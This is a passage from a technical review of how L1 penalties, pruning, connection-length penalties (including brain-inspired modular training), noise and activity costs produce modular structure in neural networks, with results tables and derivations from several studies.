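Without a penalty, this procedure kept almost the full quarter of the weights, and the remaining subnetwork lost some of its accuracy on the rule. At an L1 strength of 1, accuracy was much better with about as many weights. At a strength of 5, the subnetworks became far smaller and stayed close to the accuracy of the full network. (These strengths are five times the coefficients in the loss, so the range from 0 to 10 corresponds to coefficients from 0 to 2.)

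The researchers also measured how far each weight specialized in one rule. If p_r is the share of a weight's total effect that falls on rule r, its specialization is

z = (Σ p_r² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5).

This is 0 for a weight that affects all five rules equally, 0.375 for one that affects only two rules, both equally, and 1 for one that affects a single rule. Each layer's score is the average over its selected weights, counting those with larger effects more heavily.

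Without a penalty, the median scores for the weights leading into the three hidden layers were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 at the end of training. With a penalty strength of 1, the scores for the second and third layers rose to 0.44 and 0.48. With a strength of 5, the third layer's score rose from 0.52 a fifth of the way through training to 0.88 at the end, and with a strength of 10 it reached 0.87. The first layer remained only weakly specialized, so the networks still shared their early processing.

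The researchers suggest that early weights process inputs all the rules need, while later layers contain signals that are easier to separate by rule. Their theory of why L1 finds separate sets of weights applies only to a simplified linear model, and only if useful and useless signals are not too strongly correlated. The separate outputs may also contribute to the separation, because an L1 penalty favors units that feed only one group of outputs, much as the limit on connections did in Bullinaria's networks. Once a unit in the last hidden layer feeds only one group, every weight leading into it affects only one rule.

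At a strength of 5, the researchers also replaced |w| in the penalty with |w|^0.5 or w². The |w|^0.5 penalty, whose slope gets steeper as a weight shrinks, gave small and specialized subnetworks, as L1 did. The L2 penalty left much larger subnetworks that were less accurate and less specialized in the later layers. This agrees with the rotation example, but the comparison is not quite fair because penalties with equal coefficients aren't equally strong. At a weight of 0.1, the slope is about 1.6 times the coefficient for |w|^0.5, 1 times for L1 and 0.2 times for L2, so L2 was also the weakest penalty on small weights.

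Some of the apparent separation between rules follows from the way the researchers extracted the subnetworks. A weight leading to the outputs for ab cannot affect the outputs for a + b, so the subnetwork for addition never includes it. Removing the unselected weights cuts off the outputs of every other rule, even when the rules share all of the hidden layers. The loss of accuracy on other rules is therefore not evidence of modularity. The specialization scores for the hidden layers and the small size of the subnetworks that still perform their own rule are better evidence.

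The researchers then recombined the subnetworks without retraining them. They fed a and b to the addition subnetwork, rounded its outputs to bits, and passed the result and a to the multiplication subnetwork to compute a(a + b). In another arrangement, they computed a² and ab separately and added them. Both arrangements worked, and at strengths of 5 and 10 they were at least as accurate on a(a + b) as the full network.

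Recombination also worked without any penalty, so it didn't require sparsity, though the subnetworks were much larger. The researchers supplied the plan and the connections between the parts, and they converted each result into a form the next part could use. One could do the same with two copies of the complete network by reading only the addition outputs of the first and the multiplication outputs of the second. The experiment doesn't establish whether the network itself used its addition circuit to compute a(a + b). Csordás and colleagues found that networks are poor at this kind of internal routing.

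### Pruning until accuracy falls

Filan and colleagues stopped pruning at 90 per cent, whether or not the network needed the connections that remained. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) instead pruned as far as accuracy allowed, on tasks whose correct division into parts they already knew.

The researchers first checked whether ordinary training finds the independent parts of a task. In one task with four inputs and four outputs, outputs 1 and 2 depended only on inputs 1 and 2, and outputs 3 and 4 only on inputs 3 and 4. To measure how strongly an input connects to an output, they multiplied the absolute weights along each path between them and added up the products. The unnecessary paths were significantly weaker than the necessary ones in networks with one hidden layer, but not in networks with two or three. Every network performed the task perfectly, so the signals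 along the unnecessary paths must have largely cancelled out. All the networks had a weak L2 penalty, which did not remove these paths.

Another task tested whether networks reuse intermediate results. All 16 outputs depended on the same two intermediate results, which depended on three earlier ones, so hidden layers of three and two units were enough. Wider networks with ordinary training instead spread the computation over nearly all of their units, however many they had.

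The pruning procedure trains the network, removes a percentage of its smallest weights and trains it again for just as long. It repeats this until accuracy drops below the original network's. It then goes back to the last network that was accurate enough, halves the percentage and continues, until it can't remove even one more connection without accuracy dropping below that level.

Pruning separated the independent halves of the first task in every architecture the researchers tried. In the reuse task, it usually found the two shared units in the second hidden layer but not the three in the first. The researchers suspect that early rounds of pruning remove some connections from every unit, leaving none with the many connections that those three shared units need. They recovered the shared units in both layers by first removing whole units, starting with those whose activity least affected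 the loss, and then pruning connections.

Patil and colleagues could often reconstruct the known structure of a task using this two-stage method and an algorithm that groups units by which later units they can reach. The approach worked best when the network had more layers than the task had steps, and when many outputs used each intermediate result. If only a few outputs use a result, the network may save little by computing it once. The approach worked less well when the parts of the task shared inputs.

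They also tried two tasks with MNIST digits. In the first, a network saw two digits and identified each with a separate set of ten outputs. In 33 of 36 trials, pruning left two completely separate modules, with validation accuracy still at 99 per cent. The trials covered three widths, three depths and four random starting points, so the result did not depend on a single architecture.

In the second task, the outputs were three logical functions of the two digits' binary codes. The method usually found the three groups of output units, and deeper networks also had separate groups for the two input digits, but the middle layers usually formed a single block. Although accuracy reached 98 per cent, the researchers suggest that the networks may have been too shallow.

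### Comparison with the evolved networks

With a connection cost, Clune and colleagues' networks put the left and right inputs of the retina into different modules in 56 per cent of trials. Patil and colleagues' success rate on the two-digit task was much higher, but that task is easier to separate because no output depends on both digits. Every connection between the two halves of the network is therefore unnecessary, and pruning can remove them all. The network has to combine its two detectors in the retina problem, as in the second digit task, and there pruning also left parts of the network mixed.

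The image classifiers gained much less from pruning than the evolved networks did from a connection cost. On the "different" halves task, which most closely resembles the retina problem, they were no more clusterable in absolute terms than on the control task. One possible reason is size. Clune's networks had at most 14 hidden units, and selection could keep lowering their connection cost as long as performance held up. With 1,024 hidden units and a fixed pruning target of 90 per cent, a network can keep thousands of connections that its task does not require. The choice of measure may also contribute, because Clune and colleagues reported raw Q, and pruning can change a raw score substantially even when a network has not learned its task, as it did in the networks that failed to learn random labels. The stronger part of Clune and colleagues' result is the separation of left and right inputs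 in the evolved networks, which sparsity cannot explain as easily.

Patil and colleagues' procedure also resembles evolution in how it removes connections. It removes some, lets gradient descent adjust the weights, then tests the network and undoes the removal if performance has dropped. The clearest structural modules therefore come from combining gradient descent with selection. The L1 penalty acts through the gradient alone, and the best evidence that it promotes modularity is the functional specialization of later layers.

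## Penalties on the length of connections

By default, Clune and colleagues penalized their evolved networks for the length of each connection, whereas L1 penalties and pruning do not depend on length. Swapping two units in the same hidden layer of an ordinary network, along with all their connections, leaves the network's function and its L1 and L2 penalties unchanged. Because of this symmetry, training does not favor placing units that work together side by side.

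The symmetry does not prevent modules from forming. Q and n-cut also do not depend on the order of the units, so a network can have two distinct modules whose units are scattered across each layer. A clustering algorithm could still find these modules, even though a drawing of the network would look tangled. A penalty on length might only move each module's units closer together, or it might change the wiring and create new modules.

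A small example shows that a length penalty can favour a change in the wiring. Four units in a row feed four units in the row above, through eight connections of weight 1. In the modular version, the two units on the left each feed both units on the left above, and the two on the right do the same on their side. In the ring version, each unit feeds the one directly above it and that unit's right-hand neighbour, except that the last unit's second connection goes to the first unit above. Both versions have an L1 penalty of 8 and an L2 penalty of 8, but the connections cover a total sideways distance of 4 in the modular version and 6 in the ring. Reordering the units cannot shorten the ring, because its connections form one closed loop and at least two of them must cross each of the three gaps between neighbouring positions. If both versions could do a task equally well, only a length penalty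 would favour the modular one.

Penalties on connection length predate the evolution experiments. In *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, Jacobs and Jordan (1992) simulated networks with such a bias. The networks tended to break tasks into subtasks, and the parts of recurrent networks became less dependent on one another. *Improved robustness and functional localization in topographic CNNs through weight similarity* (2025) describes the bias as a penalty on each weight proportional to the distance it spans. It adds that neighbouring units in these networks came to respond to similar inputs and that the networks became sparser, probably because they lost long connections.

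### Brain-inspired modular training

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, revived the idea to make networks easier to interpret. Their method, brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), places each layer in a horizontal row of width A, with a vertical gap y\* between rows. A connection between units at horizontal positions x and x′ has length

d = |x − x′| + y\*,

and the network minimizes

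task loss + λ · (Σ d · |w| + Σ y\* · |b|),

where w stands for the weights, b for the biases, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting A to 0 makes all connections equally long and turns the method into an ordinary L1 penalty.

For tasks based on formulas, Liu and colleagues used A = 2 and y\* = 0.1. A connection to the unit directly above then has length 0.1, and one between opposite ends of neighbouring rows has length of about 2.1. With a weight of 1 and λ = 0.01, the near connection adds 0.001 to the loss and the far one adds 0.021. In effect, each weight has its own L1 penalty, with a strength of λ times the connection's length. If the task loss for each weight is ½(w − 0.01)², so that the task alone would set it to 0.01, the penalty shrinks the near weight to 0.009 and the far one to zero.

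Gradient descent can get stuck in a poor layout. Suppose a useful unit starts at the wrong end of its layer. To move its function to the other end, gradient descent would have to weaken working connections while building new ones, which could raise the task loss along the way. BIMT avoids this by swapping units. Every 200 steps, it ranks the units in each layer by the total absolute weight of their connections and selects the top few (6 in the formula tasks). For each of these, it makes the swap within the layer that lowers the connection cost most, if any swap lowers it.

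A swap changes which connections are penalized heavily from then on, but not the network's function or its Q. BIMT, like Patil and colleagues' pruning procedure, combines gradient descent with a discrete search that keeps a change only if it helps.

Liu and colleagues compared the effects of an L1 penalty, the length penalty and swapping on networks trained to compute x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. Both outputs need the same two products, which a network could compute in separate modules. The L1 penalty alone gave a sparse network with no visible modules. Adding either the length penalty or swapping made the network easier to interpret, and adding both gave the simplest circuit, with two parallel modules. The network trained with all three had a higher test loss than one trained without any penalty, but a lower test loss than the one trained with L1 alone.

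This comparison relies on looking at drawings, but Liu and colleagues also measured how well the networks performed after small weights were removed. Networks trained with the length penalty did best, with or without swapping. In this example, the length penalty seems to be mainly responsible for concentrating the computation in a few connections, and swapping mainly improves the layout.

### Recovering known structure

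Liu and colleagues then tested formulas with known structure. In one task, the outputs were x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, which have no inputs in common, and BIMT split the network into two parallel modules, one for each output. In another, the outputs were x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², and one hidden layer ended up with three active units, one for each square. In a task that required the distance between two points, a single active unit in a late layer closely tracked the squared distance, leaving only a square root to compute.

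The last two results are notable because ordinary networks tend to spread intermediate results over many units, as Patil and colleagues found. The two independent outputs are an easier case, like the two separately identified digits in their study.

The researchers compared BIMT with an L1 penalty and with no penalty on eight tasks, with five random starts for each.

| Task and measure | Result, no penalty | Result, L1 | Result, BIMT | Q, no penalty | Q, L1 | Q, BIMT |
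|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent formulas (loss) | 0.0052 | 0.0079 | 0.0074 | 0.207 | 0.512 | 0.581 |
| Shared squares (loss) | 0.000011 | 0.000012 | 0.000080 | 0.151 | 0.456 | 0.543 |
| Distance between points (loss) | 0.00012 | 0.00018 | 0.0013 | 0.145 | 0.328 | 0.392 |
| Two interlocking crescents (accuracy) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.291 | 0.289 | 0.338 |
| Addition modulo 59 (accuracy) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.194 | 0.435 | 0.535 |
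| Combining permutations (accuracy) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.129 | 0.371 | 0.634 |
| Inferring a slope from an example (loss) | 0.000078 | 0.000072 | 0.00018 | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.161 |
| MNIST digits (accuracy) | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 0.073 | 0.099 | 0.238 |

Accuracy hardly fell. The losses on the formula tasks stayed small, but the loss rose about elevenfold on the distance task and about sevenfold on the shared squares.

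BIMT had the highest average Q on every task. Since Q ignores the order of the units, the wiring itself must differ, not just how tidily it is drawn. However, much of the rise in Q comes from the L1 part of the penalty, which alone produced between 71 and 82 per cent of it on the three formula tasks and modular addition, but only about a sixth on the digits.

The table gives raw Q without comparing it to shuffled copies, so some of the rise may reflect sparsity or uneven weights. The overall strength of the penalty may also have differed. With A = 0 and y\* = 0.1, every connection has length 0.1, whereas with A = 2 the average length over all pairs of positions is about 0.77. Removing the effect of distance therefore also makes the penalty much weaker, unless λ increases to compensate.

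The slope task used a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The researchers could swap whole attention heads (parts of the network that select information from other positions in the input), but they could swap individual units only within a head. Layers that add their results to a common stream also had to order their units the same way. The researchers left out layer normalization, a standard step that rescales signals, because it conflicted with sparsity. The transformer's Q of 0.161 is the lowest BIMT score in the table.

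### Modules that depend on one another

Modular addition shows why modules that are visible in a network's connections need a functional test. A network received two numbers from 0 to 58, each represented by 32 adjustable values, and had to output their sum modulo 59. After it was trained with BIMT, a drawing of its connections looked like a tree with three separate roots, each a module. Two of the modules arranged the numbers in a circle, and the third arranged them in a three-dimensional bow tie.

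With all three modules, accuracy was 100 per cent. Removing one reduced it to 15, 29 or 34 per cent, depending on which one. The modules behave more like partial clues that the network adds together than like the voters to which Liu and colleagues compare them, whose majority corrects errors. If each module could find the answer alone, two should usually manage without the third.

A circle of numbers could work this way. Suppose a module scores each candidate answer by the cosine of its angle from the correct answer. With 59 evenly spaced numbers, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours on the circle score cos(2π/59), or about 0.994, so a small error can give a neighbour the highest score. A second module that arranges the numbers in a different order gives high scores to different neighbours, so adding the two modules' scores widens the correct answer's lead.

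These modules are separate in the wiring, but none performs a subtask whose success an experimenter could check on its own. They also vary between runs, so the task alone can't determine the details of the decomposition. Most random starts led to an odd number of modules, which Liu and colleagues take as support for the idea that the modules vote. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.000001 to the initial weights left most modules in the same places but considerably changed the connections from the second layer to the output.

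The permutation task also shows the risk of inferring what a network computes from a picture of it. The task involved the 24 ways of reordering four objects, and BIMT left the network with nine active values to represent each one. The network had learned some of the group's structure, since one of the values distinguished even from odd permutations. But the nine values were not simply the nine entries of the 3-by-3 matrices that mathematicians can use to represent the same reorderings, although the matching number suggested they might be. When the researchers tried to obtain the values from such matrices by a linear transformation, the best fit left an error of 56 per cent of the values' total squared size.

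### Testing what the modules do

If a length penalty separates functions, the units for each function should be easier to find. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested this on MNIST classifiers. Nainani ran a network on an image of a 3, but replaced one unit's activity with its activity from a run on an 8. If this moves the outputs towards those for the 8, the unit helps to detect the closed loops that distinguish the two digits. The most influential units form a circuit for loops. Nainani used other pairs, such as 9 and 4, to find a circuit for straight lines.

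Nainani compared five training methods by how closely the circuit's output scores matched those of the full network.

| Training method | Gap, loops | Gap, lines | Sparsity of loop circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 98.6% |
| L1 and length | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 98.2% |
| L1 and swapping | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 96.3% |
| L1 only | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 95.5% |
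| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 86.4% |

BIMT gave the sparsest circuits and the smallest average gaps, and Nainani concludes that it outperforms the other methods. On straight lines, though, the results for BIMT and L1 are well within each other's margins of error. The loop circuits from these two networks also told 3 from 8 with similar accuracy, 97 and 96 per cent. Finding a circuit took only about 2 per cent less time with BIMT than with no penalty, while swapping raised memory use during training by about half.

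Each method had only one trained network, so the margins reflect the choice of images, not variation between training runs. Networks with penalized weights may also produce smaller output scores, which would shrink the gap even if the circuit were no better. The experiment shows that BIMT networks have compact circuits, but it doesn't test whether loops and lines depend on different units.

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, came closer to such a test. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to train agents to move through small grids towards a goal. The networks received the positions of objects relative to the agent and chose the direction of each step. The researchers combined swapping with a penalty based on the logarithm of 1 plus the product of a connection's length and absolute weight.

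The logarithm makes the penalty smaller when the same total weight is concentrated in fewer connections. Ignoring length, the penalty is 2 · ln 2 ≈ 1.39 for two weights of 1 and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for one weight of 2. An L1 penalty is 2 in both cases. In Kashtan and colleagues' two-by-two example, where the L1 penalty is the same for both solutions, the logarithmic penalty is 1.39 for the modular matrix and 1.62 for the mixed one.

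As the penalty increased, the networks divided into modules for movement along different axes. In a task where the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys, both modules continued to use the signal that identified the key, since both needed it. In the video game Pong, the network formed only one module, so the method does not split the network in every task.

To test the modules, Soligo and colleagues set all the parameters of one module to −50, which in effect disabled it. In an agent that moved in three dimensions, disabling one module reduced forward and backward steps by 83 per cent. In a key-finding agent, disabling one module reduced up and down steps by 95 per cent. With a weaker penalty, the modules were less clearly separated. Disabling the module for vertical movement still reduced vertical steps by 91 per cent, but disabling the module for horizontal movement reduced horizontal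 steps by only 42 per cent.

Part of this effect may be trivial. If a module includes the output units for certain steps, forcing those outputs far down will suppress those steps regardless of how the rest of the network works. In the tasks with moving obstacles, the share of actions that ended in failure didn't rise when the researchers disabled a module. This is a better sign of separation, because the remaining modules could still make sensible decisions.

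At the penalty strength where these modules appeared, the success rate fell by an average of 11.4 per cent in the two-dimensional obstacle task and 12.5 per cent in the three-dimensional one, but by only 0.8 per cent in the key task. The networks had 89 to 96.5 per cent fewer parameters than networks without the penalty. Removing either the distance weighting or the swapping made them less modular, which is evidence that distance affects the wiring. Repeating the disabling test on equally sparse L1 networks would show more directly whether distance also separates the functions.

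### Recurrent networks laid out in space

Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 20 cognitive tasks without any spatial cost, and groups of units specialized in steps that several tasks shared. *Growing Brains* applied BIMT to the same tasks, using a network with 400 hidden units arranged on a 20-by-20 grid. About 100 units remained important after training. The researchers grouped these by function, using Yang and colleagues' method, and found that units in the same group lay close together.

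In the BIMT network, fewer units lacked an immediate neighbour from their own group than in its shuffled copies, and the groups were less spread out. The L1 network failed this test, as expected, because the reordering symmetry makes all arrangements of its units equally good. The test therefore shows that BIMT places units of the same functional group near each other, but it does not show that BIMT creates the groups.

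The wiring adds some evidence of a deeper effect. Most strong connections in the BIMT network were short, so units with similar functions also tended to connect to each other. There was a smaller peak in strong connections at a length of about 0.6, and those connections may link different modules. A network can solve the 20 tasks without connections between different hidden units, so the researchers also tried 84 harder tasks that need them, and functional and spatial groups again coincided. BIMT balanced error and sparsity better than L1 when the units lay on a grid, but about equally well when they lay in a single line.

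Related work gives the units fixed positions in three-dimensional space. In *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links* (2023), Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues trained such networks on a simple inference task while penalizing long-range communication. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) describes the resulting networks as sparse, modular and "small-world", and reports that they still performed well. A small-world network has dense local clusters and enough long links to connect any two units in a few steps.

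The fixed positions matter. Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025) point out in *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* that if distance were only penalised and units could move freely, they would probably all gather at the centre. Every connection would then be short, and the penalty would no longer favour one pattern of wiring over another. BIMT avoids this because its swaps only exchange the positions of two units.

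Mészáros and colleagues instead trained networks in which distance could be useful. The units communicated by brief pulses, which took longer to reach more distant units. Gradient descent adjusted the units' positions as well as the weights, so the network could learn delays that helped it recognise spoken digits. The researchers compared a plain L1 penalty with one that grew with distance, dividing all distances by their average to keep the overall strength comparable. This is a fairer comparison than setting A to 0 in BIMT.

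Over 20 random starts, modularity rose steadily with the strength of the distance penalty. With plain L1, it peaked before the strongest setting. At the strongest setting, the plain L1 networks no longer needed their recurrent connections, so their modularity score is little guide to how they worked. Stronger penalties also reduced accuracy. Another measure, which counts how often three units all connect to one another, was higher with plain L1 than with the distance penalty. Mészáros and colleagues say the precise function of the spatial clusters remains unclear.

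Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, separated the effect of spatial layout from that of restricted inputs and outputs. They trained 100 networks of each type on a memory task. Each network had 100 units, each representing a region of the human brain, and all the networks had an L2 penalty of the same overall strength.

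| Type of network | Final accuracy | Training passes until performance settled |
|---|---|---|
| No spatial constraints | 92% | 4,019 |
| Restricted inputs and outputs | 74% | 21,150 |
| Restricted, with brain distances in the penalty | 76% | 11,729 |

The restrictions account for the drop in accuracy, and adding the brain's distances to the penalty made learning faster. These networks first came to match the spatial pattern closely, then partly departed from it as they mastered the task. In this later stage, local clustering increased, but so did connections between clusters and long connections. The penalty favoured weights that declined with distance but did not forbid long connections, and some of these evidently helped with the task enough to outweigh the penalty.

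Modular wiring may not help a network that has no penalty on wiring. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) imposed modular recurrent wiring by hand, keeping the number of connections the same. It tested completely separate modules and modules that received a tenth of their connections from outside. Neither performed differently from random wiring.

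## Noise and the cost of neural activity

A connection cost depends only on a network's weights. Random noise in the units' signals also penalizes connections, but by an amount that depends on how active the units are on the training data. A direct penalty on activity has a similar effect. Neither the noise nor the activity penalty requires the goal to change.

### Evolution with unreliable parts

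In *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2023) evolved Boolean networks, in which each node is on or off and a lookup table determines its next state from its inputs. At each update, every node had about a 1 per cent chance of flipping to the wrong state. Selection favoured networks that still gave the right answer several steps later.

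In one task, the network had to compute AND for two separate pairs of inputs. Networks that evolved with noise split into two unconnected modules, while those that evolved without it looked like random graphs. When the two ANDs shared an input, the networks generally kept two modules and linked them only to pass on that input. McCourt and colleagues suggest that noise selects against unnecessary connections because each one gives errors another route to the output. They cite a 2011 study by Høverstad as earlier evidence from small neural networks.

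The noise also led networks to evolve error-correcting codes, which helped them tolerate mutations as well as noise. The protection against mutations is specific to evolution, but errors spread along connections however a network was trained.

### Noise that grows with activity

Qian, Liang and Fiete tested the idea under gradient descent in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*. Their networks received four independent numbers between −2 and 2 and had to output four numbers, each a different random nonlinear function of one input. The networks had three fully connected hidden layers of 32 leaky ReLU units, which pass on positive totals unchanged and multiply negative ones by 0.1.

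During training, the researchers added random noise to each hidden unit's activity h, with

variance of the noise = σ² · |h|^α,

where σ sets the overall strength. If a unit's activity is 4, the variance is σ² when α = 0 (additive noise), 4σ² when α = 1 (Poisson noise, since the variance of a Poisson distribution also grows in proportion to its mean) and 16σ² when α = 2 (multiplicative noise). The firing of real neurons is consistent with Poisson statistics in some cases.

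The researchers counted modules by the eigenvalue gap, using the similarity of two units' incoming weights as the strength of the link between them. Four modules should produce four eigenvalues near 0 and the rest near 1. This pattern appeared with Poisson and multiplicative noise, but not with additive noise. The pattern is better evidence of modularity than a rise in Q because the number of clusters matches the number of subtasks. However, the task is easy to separate because no output depends on more than one input.

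In small networks with multiplicative noise, raising the noise strength σ made the modules clearer, as shown by a wider gap after the fourth eigenvalue. It also raised the test error, even though the researchers switched the noise off for testing. They used σ = 0.1 in the main experiments as a compromise.

### What the noise adds to the loss

The effect of the noise is easiest to calculate in a network with one hidden layer. If w_kj is the weight from hidden unit j to output k, a noise value η_j in unit j shifts that output by w_kj · η_j. The noise values are independent and average zero, so they cancel on average except where each multiplies itself. The expected squared error therefore rises by

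ΔL = σ² · Σ w_kj² · |h_j|^α,

where the sum covers every hidden unit j and output k.

With α = 0, the penalty no longer depends on activity and becomes an L2 penalty on the outgoing weights. This penalty does not change when the hidden layer rotates. A ReLU network can also avoid most of it by rescaling its units. Making a unit's activity 10 times larger and its outgoing weights 10 times smaller reduces the penalty by a factor of 100. With α = 1 the same rescaling reduces it by a factor of 10, and with α = 2 it has no effect.

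Multiplicative noise does not favour separation in a linear network. If the inputs are independent and have mean zero and variance v, the average extra loss is

σ² · v · Σ_j (sum of squared outgoing weights of unit j) · (sum of squared incoming weights of unit j).

In the linear network that copies two inputs to two outputs, both sums equal 1 for each hidden unit at every angle of rotation, so mixing the signals adds no penalty. Qian and colleagues also trained a linear network with α = 2 and found no modules. That network had no biases and had the easier task of copying its inputs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of linearity.

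Poisson noise can produce modules even in a linear network if only one input is nonzero at a time. The cost then depends on the absolute values of the incoming weights instead of their squares. In the two-input example, mixing both signals equally raises the cost by 41 per cent. A linear network with 32 hidden units divided them into four groups when trained on such inputs.

For nonlinear networks, Qian and colleagues offer an approximation rather than a proof. In it, the activation function strengthens or weakens the penalty on each unit depending on the input. This suggests that the form of the activation function matters, but it doesn't explain why mixing signals should carry a high penalty.

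### Why mixing costs more when activity cannot be negative

*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) gives a clearer reason in its theory of activity costs. A ReLU unit needs a bias of at least 1 to transmit a signal that runs from −1 to 1 without cutting off the negative part, and that bias adds to the unit's activity on every input.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. Compare a unit that carries one of them with a unit that carries an equal mixture:

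- separate: h = x₁ + 1, with mean squared activity 1/3 + 1 = 4/3
- mixed: h = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 + √2, with mean squared activity 1/3 + 2 = 7/3

Both signals have a variance of 1/3, but the mixed unit needs a larger bias because x₁ and x₂ can be −1 at the same time. If the outgoing weights have the same sum of squares, the cost of multiplicative noise is also 7/4 times as large in the mixed unit. For Poisson noise, the cost depends on average activity, which is 1 in the separate unit and about 1.41 in the mixed one.

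Whittington and colleagues proved a general version. Let each unit j carry a weighted sum of independent factors, with weights m_jk, plus a bias that keeps it from going negative. If the factors have variance v and range from −a to a, the lowest possible total mean squared activity is

(1 + a²/v) · C + a² · Σ |m_jk| · |m_jl|,

where C is the total variance of the units' signals and the sum covers every unit j and every pair of different factors k and l. With C held fixed, only the second term can change, and it is zero only when every unit carries at most one factor.

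In experiments, linear networks with one hidden layer learned from data in which six factors were mixed together. Their units specialized when training penalized negative activity, total activity and weights, but not when any one of these penalties was removed. The weight penalty matters because the network could otherwise shrink its activity and compensate with larger weights. ReLU networks with five hidden layers separated the factors in every layer when the inputs were linear mixtures of them, but only in the later layers when the inputs were cubed.

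In a correction, Whittington and colleagues narrowed the theorem by adding the assumption that each unit's activity is a linear function of the factors. Without this assumption, the result is false for networks that reconstruct mixed data. A nonlinear network can avoid the bias by using one unit for the positive half of a signal and another for the negative half. Their counterexample has four such units, each responding to a mixture of two factors. Its mean squared activity is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with output weights of the same size.

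If each of the four units instead carries half of a single factor, the activity is also 2/3, so penalizing activity favours neither mixing nor separation. The bias argument therefore applies only to units that transmit the whole range of a signal, and the case for specialization in nonlinear networks depends on experiments.

### Which combinations occur in the data

The argument also depends on whether the factors reach their lowest values together, which is why Dorrell and colleagues found that range matters more than independence. Let b be the bias of a mixed unit, and b₁ and b₂ the biases of two separate units that carry the same signals. When the factors are uncorrelated, mixing is cheaper if

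b² < b₁² + b₂².

Suppose the data contain all four combinations of −1 and 1 equally often. A unit that adds the two factors needs a bias of 2. The square of that bias is 4, which is greater than the 1 + 1 for two separate units, so separate units have a smaller activity penalty. If the only combinations are instead (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the factors are still uncorrelated, but their sum never falls below −1. The mixed unit then needs a bias of only 1, and because its square is less than 1 + 1, the mixed unit has the smaller penalty.

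When two factors s₁ and s₂ may be correlated, the exact condition for specialization in the linear model is that

(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² + 2w₁w₂ · ⟨s₁s₂⟩ > (w₁ · min s₁)² + (w₂ · min s₂)²

for every pair of nonzero weights w₁ and w₂. Here min is the lowest value in the data and the angle brackets mean an average. (The factors must have mean zero and extend at least as far above zero as below it.) If the factors take only the values −1 and 1 and all four combinations occur, the condition holds for any correlation short of a perfect one. Dorrell and colleagues also built a dataset in which removing a single point changed the best solution from separate units to mixed ones.

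The same pattern appeared in linear recurrent networks that tracked an agent's position and its distance and direction from a reward. The reward was placed at random in some rooms and in one of two fixed places in others. The units kept the two kinds of information separate as long as some rooms had randomly placed rewards, even though position and reward were correlated overall. The units mixed the two only when every room used the fixed places.

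One rare example should not have this much influence in practice. The theory assumes the network reproduces the factors perfectly, but Dorrell and colleagues show that a network allowed small errors ignores very rare combinations. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the theory to inputs in which the factors overlap. For these inputs, an L2 penalty on the weights encourages the network to represent overlapping factors in similar ways. This can make the network mix factors it would otherwise separate, or sometimes do the reverse.

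In the retina problem, objects appear on the left and right in every combination, which favours separate detectors. But the theory applies to networks that must preserve both factors, and a network that computes "left AND right" has to preserve only whether both objects are present. An activity cost might therefore produce units that count objects instead of a detector for each side.

### Replacing the noise with a penalty

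Qian and colleagues turned their formula into a weighted-activity penalty that needs no random noise. It adds up w² · |h|^α over all connections in all layers, where w is the connection's weight and h is the activity of the unit that sends the signal. The penalty leaves out how noise builds up from layer to layer, but it still produced four modules with both α = 1 and α = 2. They compared it with other methods on the same task.

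| Training method | Structure of the weights |
|---|---|
| Weighted-activity penalty, leaky ReLU units | Four clear modules |
| The same penalty, sigmoid units | Less modular |
| The same penalty, tanh units | Slightly less modular than with sigmoid units |
| Penalty on squared activity alone | Modules, but some units stop responding |
| L2 penalty on weights | No modules |
| L1 penalty on weights | Very sparse, with unstable eigenvalues |
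| Dropout, with 5 per cent of units off | Modules |

The weighted-activity penalty has almost no effect on units with almost no outgoing weight, so they stay available for later use. A penalty on activity alone pushes units towards zero activity whether or not anything depends on them. The L1 result may be partly due to the measure, which rescales every unit's incoming weights to the same length. A unit whose incoming weights have shrunk almost to zero then counts as much as a working one, though its remaining weights may be mostly random.

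Sigmoid and tanh units level off when their total input is large, which Qian and colleagues had predicted would weaken the penalty. They add that tanh is close to linear for small inputs, where multiplicative noise does not favor separating signals. The results fit the earlier multitask experiments, in which most tanh networks formed only two clusters. Some of those tanh units also could not have negative activity, so preventing negative activity is not sufficient for specialization.

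In two variants of the task, the penalty also led the network to mix signals only where the task required it. In one, the network had to mix two of the inputs before applying the four functions. Its first layer formed three modules, one of which handled both of these inputs, and later layers formed four. In the other, the network had to mix two of the functions' outputs, and it kept four separate channels until the last layer.

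Noise does not always separate signals. Dropout acts like multiplicative noise, because switching a unit off causes an error proportional to its activity, but it also favours keeping backup copies of a signal. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) cites work by Marshall and Kirchner in which dropout made units respond to several features, because protecting each feature required spreading it over many units. In the paper's own tests, with dropout rates of up to 90 per cent, networks represented up to 50 per cent fewer features. Those rates are far above the 5 per cent that Qian and colleagues used, so the strength of dropout may determine which effect dominates.

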